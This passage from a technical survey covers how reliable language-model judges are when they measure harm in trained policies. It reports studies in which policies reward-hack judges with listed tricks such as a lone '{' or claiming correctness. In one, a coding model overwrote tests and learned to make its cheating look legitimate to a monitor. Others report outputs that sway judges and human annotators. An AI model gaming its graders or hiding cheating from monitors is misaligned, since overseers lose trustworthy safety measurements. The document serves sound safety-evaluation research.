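The researchers studied 14 known tricks for fooling judges of math answers, such as replying with a single "{" or simply claiming to be correct. Their policy, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, almost never used these tricks on its own, so the researchers added examples of them to its fine-tuning data at chosen rates. They then ran GRPO 36 times with seven judges. The policy exploited the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 it began with the trick that had the highest exposure. The trick that the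 judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs. In ten further runs, the researchers predicted the first trick before training and were right in nine.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems, where the judge accepted few responses. GRPO therefore gave each accepted trick about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on easy problems.

The test can help a developer decide which weakness to fix first, but it does not show that a judge is safe. When the researchers blocked a winning trick in two runs, the policy began to exploit another one only 10 or 20 steps later than before. The test also covers only tricks that someone has already listed, and the evidence comes from one small model and one subject. A safety team could try the test on forms of harmful output, such as a refusal followed by the requested information, but Lyu and colleagues did not study harm.

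Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested the grading criteria rather than the judge. They wrote 169 tasks that call for a definite conclusion the supplied evidence cannot support, so an honest answer has to explain why the evidence is insufficient. For each task, a language model wrote a rubric, and Claude Opus 5 tried to write an answer that would score well on it. Claude Haiku 4.5 then used the rubric to grade that answer and an honest one. The rubric counted as exploited if Claude Opus 5's answer scored at least as high as the honest one and broke the task's written rules on which claims the evidence allowed. Claude Opus 5 also decided whether an answer broke those rules.

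One task was to give the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the evidence included no prevention trials. The generated rubric gave full credit for "0.0%" on one criterion. The attacker gave that figure and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

On 150 of the tasks, the share of exploited rubrics ranged from 8% for those written by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those written by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, it ranged from 36% to 98%. Telling three of the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered their rates on those tasks to between 22% and 49%. Rubrics based on the tasks' written rules were never exploited on the same 45 tasks, but this is partly because those rules also determined what counted as a violation.

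The result also depended on which model checked for violations. For one set of 45 rubrics and attacks, the measured exploitation rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6. The researchers did not establish which rate was correct. The study did not train a policy, so it shows that the rubrics have loopholes but not that a policy would find them during training.

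### Judges that age or change version

A judge can become less accurate without changing, because the models it evaluates change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. Each judge picked the correct answer from a pair. Across three judge models and three training methods, accuracy on math problems was 0.9 to 6.2 points lower for the newer models' answers. Judges trained on newer answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on them, and most remained nearly as good at judging older ones. The study covered only judges trained specifically for the task, so the accuracy of general-purpose models given grading instructions may change differently.

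A judge's accuracy can decline faster when the policy trains against it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model on coding tasks that it could cheat on by overwriting the tests, and penalized it when a monitor detected cheating. The monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its accuracy during training. Language-model judges were less accurate by the last 20 steps, though stronger judges declined less. The policy had learned to make cheating look legitimate. In runs without a monitor, 5% of the cheating answers included an explanation after the code, compared with 29% in runs with a judge as the monitor. A monitor used in training is therefore not a fair measure of the trained model, even if it was accurate beforehand.

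When a developer replaces an aging judge, scores from before and after the change may not be comparable. In the check of 100 verdicts by Zhang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with people on 86 and the newer Sonnet 4.6 on 81. The newer version was stricter, wrongly failing 18 instead of 13. On that sample, an unchanged policy would appear 5 points worse if a developer switched versions between two reports. A difference of five verdicts could be chance, but a developer can avoid relying on that comparison by rescoring saved outputs, as Lee and colleagues did when Jev changed version. If the new judge learns from new human labels, the training judge should not also learn from them, since that would make the two judges' errors more alike.

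### The cost of withholding the best judge

If a developer keeps its most accurate judge for evaluation, it has to train the model with a less accurate one, which may make the model less safe. Wang's *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) provides indirect evidence for this objection. Wang trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters on math problems, using judges that could not see the correct answers. The model's accuracy before this training was 33%.

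| Training judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted late in training | Policy's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 16% | 47% | 33% |

Training with the weakest judge severely degraded the policy. With the strongest judge, the policy neither worsened nor improved, but rewards based on the correct answers did not clearly improve this small model either. A weaker judge does not always do so much harm. When Zhang and colleagues replaced their training judge with a smaller model of 32 billion parameters, the policy's quality hardly changed. Their written criteria specified what a good answer must contain, which left less for the judge to decide.

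The objection is a good reason to use the best judge in training. It is not a reason to use the same judge for evaluation, since independence only requires keeping some judge out of training. Suppose 20% of a policy's responses are harmful. Judge A misses 5% of harmful responses and judge B misses 15%. If training makes every flagged response harmless and changes nothing else, these are the possible results:

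| Trained with | Evaluated with | True harm | Measured harm, if misses are independent | Measured harm, if B misses everything A misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 1% | 0.85% | 0% |
| B | A | 3% | 2.85% | 2% |

Training with the better judge leaves a third as much harm as training with the weaker one. If the judges' misses are independent, the developer can then use the weaker judge to measure the remaining harm well. But if the weaker judge misses everything the better one does, the developer still gets the safer model but measures none of its remaining harm. Having people label 1,000 randomly chosen outputs can distinguish these cases, since about ten of the outputs would be harmful.

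Withholding the better judge from training makes more sense when it is mainly used to decide whether to release a model. A developer may accept somewhat more ordinary harm for a better chance of catching a rare but catastrophic failure, particularly if training against the judge would teach the model to hide that failure.

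## Correcting judge scores with human labels

A developer who can pay people to label 1,000 outputs may wonder why they need a separate evaluation judge. If the labels show that a judge is accurate, it seems not to matter where else the developer has used it. The engineer Hamel Husain makes a similar argument in *Can I use the same model for both the main task and evaluation?* (2025) about teams that use one model both to run an application and to judge it. He thinks this is usually fine, because judging is a different task and what counts is how well the judge agrees with people. He recommends giving the judge narrow yes-or-no questions, checking its error rates on held-out labeled examples, and trying another model only if the first one agrees poorly with people.

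A judge's net error can be similar for its own company's model and for other models. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a language-model judge helped check whether titles recommended by four models were in a catalog. The judge came from the same company as one of the models, and its net error was about 4 percentage points for that model and about the same for the other three.

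Independence matters only insofar as it makes a judge more accurate, so a related judge that misses 5% of harmful outputs is better than an unrelated one that misses 30%. This comparison holds only if the judges have those miss rates on the outputs the developer is reporting on. Husain's advice is about using a model to grade an application, not a policy trained for hundreds of steps to produce outputs the judge accepts.

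### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Two numbers describe a yes-or-no judge. Its *sensitivity* is the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless outputs that it passes. In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen showed how to use these numbers to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Applied to a judge, their formula is:

True rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

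Suppose a judge flags 3% of a trained policy's outputs, and the judge's specificity and sensitivity, estimated from human labels collected before training, are 0.98 and 0.90. The estimated harm rate is (0.03 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 1.1%. The correction is large because the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs, and these false positives make up about two-thirds of its flags.

Low rates change the most. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the formula to a judge that decided whether two reviews of a scientific paper made the same criticism. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, so the formula corrects a raw rate of 5% to 2.1% but leaves one of 20% at 20%.

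The judge's error rates are also estimates, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a confidence interval that accounts for their uncertainty. If the judge scored 10,000 outputs and its error rates were estimated from 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful examples, the 95% interval around 1.1% is roughly 0.1% to 2.2%. Most of that width comes from uncertainty about specificity, so a team measuring rare harm needs many labeled harmless outputs. For one catalog in the study of recommended titles, the researchers had only three labels from which to estimate specificity, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

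### Why old labels fail after training

Now suppose training has removed most of the harm the judge recognizes, so its sensitivity on the new outputs is 0.40. The judge still flags 3%, but the estimate becomes 0.01/0.38, or 2.6%. A developer who used the old sensitivity would report less than half the true rate.

The fall to 0.40 is hypothetical, but training does change which errors remain. Lee and colleagues counted harm in four ways across the 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. In 37 of the 44 comparisons, the judge confidently passed a larger share of the harm late in training than early. In Wang's math experiment, even the strongest judge caught far fewer wrong answers by the end.

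*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* describes the Rogan–Gladen estimate as robust when the labeled examples and the test outputs differ, but this is true only of differences in how common harmful outputs are. For example, the formula still works if half the labeled examples and only 1% of the test outputs are harmful, provided the judge catches the same share of harmful outputs in both. Training against the judge breaks that condition because it changes what the harmful outputs look like.

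The formula can't correct the score when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. Its automatic quality gate failed none of 100 test conversations, in which people confirmed 23 defects. With a flagged rate of zero, the formula gives zero if specificity is perfect and a negative number otherwise. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so the notes didn't affect the result. To validate the reported figure, human labels must therefore check both the judge's verdicts and how the software turns them into that figure.

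Further statistical analysis of the judge's own scores cannot replace human labels. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that a judge's comparisons alone cannot separate an answer's quality from the judge's preference for how it is presented. MINTADJUST, the correction from machine translation, uses other metrics instead of human labels, so any errors those metrics share carry over into the corrected scores.

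### Prediction-powered inference

A developer with labels for the trained policy's own outputs can use a simpler correction. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, described a general way to combine many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements. For a harm rate, with 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, the estimate is:

Harm rate = judge's average over many outputs + average of (human label − judge's verdict) over a random labeled sample

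Suppose the judge flags 3% of 10,000 outputs, and people label another 1,000 random outputs from the same policy. In that sample, the judge flags 30 outputs, of which 10 are harmful, and passes 970, of which 16 are harmful. People find 26 harmful outputs in total and the judge flags 30, so the average difference is −0.4 percentage points. Adding this to the judge's 3% gives an estimated harmful output rate of 2.6%, without requiring the judge's sensitivity to be known.

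The method makes no assumption about the judge's accuracy, but it requires the judge to be independent of the labeled data and the labeled and unlabeled outputs to come from the same distribution. A judge that supplied the training reward can meet both conditions, since the labels are new and both sets of outputs are drawn randomly from the finished policy. Any blind spot that training has enlarged shows up in the labeled sample and is included in the correction. The guarantee fails if the team tuned the judge on these labels, used them to pick the checkpoint, or collected them from an earlier version of the policy.

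A bad judge still makes the estimate less precise. Here are the 95% intervals for the example, if the true rate is 2.6%:

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's flags alone | 3.0% | 2.7% to 3.3% |
| Rogan–Gladen, treating the old error rates as exact | 1.1% | 0.8% to 1.5% |
| Human labels alone | 2.6% | 1.6% to 3.6% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.6% | 1.4% to 3.8% |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | 2.6% | 1.7% to 3.5% |

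The two narrowest intervals both miss the true rate. The basic prediction-powered interval is valid but wider than the one from human labels alone, because the judge and people disagree on 36 of the 1,000 outputs, which is more than the 26 that are harmful. A later version, called PPI++, solves this by giving the judge a weight λ:

Harm rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate among the many outputs − flagged rate in the sample)

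Setting the weight λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best weight here is about 0.29. At that weight, the judge's scores help only by showing whether the labeled sample happened to contain unusually many or few suspicious outputs.

Researchers have begun to use the method with language-model judges, for example in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares it with the Rogan–Gladen approach and finds the weighted version more precise for yes-or-no verdicts.

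Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when a team compares two models but measures the judge's error rates only once. He used multiple-choice questions, so the true accuracy of each model was known. The table gives the accuracy of Gemma 3 minus that of Qwen 2.5, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Math | Biology |
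|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's verdicts alone | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference, separate labels | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the correction with shared error rates made an already wrong estimate much worse, and its interval (−49.3 to −19.4) was far from the true value. The formula divides by the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which was close to zero because the judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers. Dividing by such a small number magnifies any mismatch in the judge's error rates between the two models. With separate error rates, the interval included the true value but was too wide (−63.5 to +52.8) to show the direction of the difference. Prediction-powered inference got the direction right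 but overstated the difference, and its interval (+5.9 to +23.7) narrowly missed the true value.

A policy before training and after training is also two models. A developer who measures a judge's error rates only once, then uses them to correct the safety figures for both, is making the same comparison that failed here.

### How many labels a judge can save

Once people have labeled a random sample, the judge's only remaining job is to make the estimate more precise. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved how little it can contribute. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, no unbiased method that samples outputs uniformly can make the labels go further than this factor:

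Greatest saving = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

They then showed that the factor is at most 2 whenever the judge agrees with people no more often than the model succeeds at its task, which in a safety test means producing a safe output. The limit applies in the example because the policy is safe 97.4% of the time and the judge agrees with people 96.4% of the time. With the judge's sensitivity at 0.40, each human label is worth about 1.15 labels used without the judge. It would be worth 1.43 if the sensitivity had stayed at 0.90 and the true rate were 1.1%.

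High agreement is therefore poor evidence that a judge is useful. In the example, a judge that passes every output would agree with people 97.4% of the time but would not reduce the number of human labels needed.

Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible savings in human labels on two benchmarks. The savings factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Judges can save more labels when judging is much easier than the task. For instance, if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 4. But as a policy becomes safer, the judge must become more accurate to stay as useful.

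*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compares using human labels to measure a judge's error rates with using them to measure the model directly. By its formula, even a judge that is right about 98% of harmful outputs and 98% of harmless ones is worth correcting only if the harm rate is above about 2.2%. Below that, the same labels give a more precise estimate of the harm rate without the judge.

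### Rare harms

If people read 300 random outputs and find no harm, the true rate of harmful outputs could still be close to 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of drawing 300 harmless outputs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. By the *rule of three*, if none of n outputs is harmful, the upper limit on the rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 3,000 outputs with no harm found, and ruling out 0.01% takes 30,000.

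The usual formula for a prediction-powered interval can hide this problem. If people agree with the judge on all 300 outputs, the estimated variance of their disagreement is zero, which makes the interval much too narrow. A team should then use the rule of three or another method designed for small counts.

A judge can help more by guiding which outputs people read. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) treats this gain from sampling separately from the gain from a better estimate. In *stratified sampling*, which Lee and colleagues used for their 200-output audit, the team divides the outputs into groups, labels a random sample from each, and weights the results by the size of the group. Here is one way to spend 1,000 labels on 10,000 outputs, with a second judge to help pick out suspicious ones:

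| Group | Outputs | Labeled | Found harmful | Estimated harmful in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the first judge | 300 | 100 | 35 | 105 |
| Passed by the first, flagged by the second | 500 | 200 | 40 | 100 |
| Passed by both | 9,200 | 700 | 4 | 53 |

The estimates add up to 258 harmful outputs, or 2.6%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.9% to 3.2%. The same number of labels spread evenly gave an interval of 1.6% to 3.6%. Neither judge has to be independent of training for this to work, because people read a random sample of outputs from each group. A poor judge only makes the groups less useful for narrowing the interval.

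The team has to weight the labels, however, because the sample deliberately included many suspicious outputs. People found harm in 79 of the 1,000 outputs they labeled, but that 7.9% is three times the true rate. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) warns readers of the same problem in its own audit of 240 responses, which favored cases where automatic judges disagreed.

The largest group, the 9,200 outputs that both judges passed, needs the most labels, even though nearly all of them are harmless. If the team had read only 100 of these outputs and found no harm, then by the rule of three as many as 3% of the group, or 276 outputs, could still be harmful. That is more than the estimated total in the table.

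A related method aims to catch harmful responses rather than count them. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses a weak judge to select responses for people to review, so that no more than a chosen share of the harmful ones is missed. The researchers tested the method on two datasets in which 30% and 21% of the responses were harmful. A well-trained policy produces a far smaller share of harmful responses, which leaves fewer examples for learning what the judge misses.

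### When people disagree or are misled

All these corrections bring a judge's score closer to the one human annotators would give, so they also carry over the annotators' mistakes. Suppose the annotators' only mistake is to label 1% of harmless outputs as harmful. If the true rate of harmful outputs is 0.5%, the audit's estimate will be about 1.5%, however many outputs they label.

The formulas also need a single correct label for every output. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* assumes that people agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. In the audit in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, two raters discussed every disagreement until they reached a final label, but they still left 108 of the 240 responses in a middle category for ambiguous or partial compliance. GPT-4o matched the final label on 103 of the 132 clear cases. A safety report that gave only this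 78% accuracy would leave out almost half the audit. A team could instead report the harm rate twice, counting the ambiguous outputs once as harmful and once as safe. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares the judge's ratings with the full spread of human ratings instead of a single label.

The judge can also sway the people who check it. In the study of recommended titles, the labeling form displayed the judge's verdict, and the researchers acknowledge that this pulls annotators toward it. The correction depends on disagreement between people and the judge, so anything that suppresses disagreement makes the judge look more accurate than it is. In the prediction-powered example, people found 16 harmful outputs that the judge had passed. If seeing the word "safe" had made them overlook half of these, the estimate would have dropped from 2.6% to 1.8%.

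This problem is easy to avoid by hiding the judge's verdicts from annotators. For *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safety in models that process audio, annotators labeled 500 responses without knowing which model wrote them, whether a defense was active, or what the judge had decided. They disagreed with 43 of the judge's 226 unsafe verdicts and found only three harmful responses among the 274 it had passed. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), one of the researchers labeled 200 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. By those labels, the judge had caught 76% of the failures.

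A harder problem is that the policy's output may itself persuade the annotator, and hiding the judge's verdict does not help with this. Liu and colleagues' policy learned to write text that influenced two strong judges, and a policy that learns to make harmful advice sound responsible might mislead a hurried reader too. To estimate how often this happens, developers can mix in outputs that specialists have confirmed to be harmful, written in the policy's style, and count how many the annotators miss. Annotators also need time and the means to check facts, especially for medical or technical answers.

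Human labels can also do damage if they are used in training. Wahi reports that a data-loading error reversed some of the contract reviewers' decisions, and an optimizer then deleted correct compliance rules to make its agent match the wrong labels. If the next round of training uses people's verdicts on the audit sample, the next safety figure has to come from a new sample.

### What a safety report should state

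Fiedler gives a seven-point checklist for results that come from a language-model judge. It covers the choice of estimator, the source of the labels, the judge's error rates and what the confidence intervals include. For a judge that may also have shaped the policy, a report should state:

- **The judge's role in training.** Name the evaluation judge, and say whether it or a related model supplied rewards, filtered data or chose the checkpoint.
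- **The definition of harm.** Include the rule for settling disagreements between annotators and the treatment of ambiguous outputs.
- **The raw and the corrected rate.** Name the method of correction, and say which sources of uncertainty the interval covers.
- **The origin of the labels.** Say which version of the policy wrote the labeled outputs, how many there were, and how the team selected them. For a stratified sample, give the counts for each group.
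- **The judge's sensitivity and specificity on those outputs**, with intervals. If the report compares two models, give both figures for each model.
- **The labeling procedure.** Say how many people labeled each output, what they could see, and how often they agreed.
- **An upper limit in place of zero** when people found no harm.
- **The refusal rate on harmless requests.**

Fiedler adds that when the judge's error rates look bad, a team should weaken its claim rather than search for the estimator that gives the most favorable result.

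The central statement for the policy in the stratified example could read: "The judge that supplied the training reward flagged 3.0% of 10,000 outputs. People labeled 1,000 of these outputs without seeing any judge's verdict. We estimate that 2.6% of outputs are harmful (95% interval 1.9% to 3.2%) and that the judge fails to flag about three-fifths of the harmful ones."
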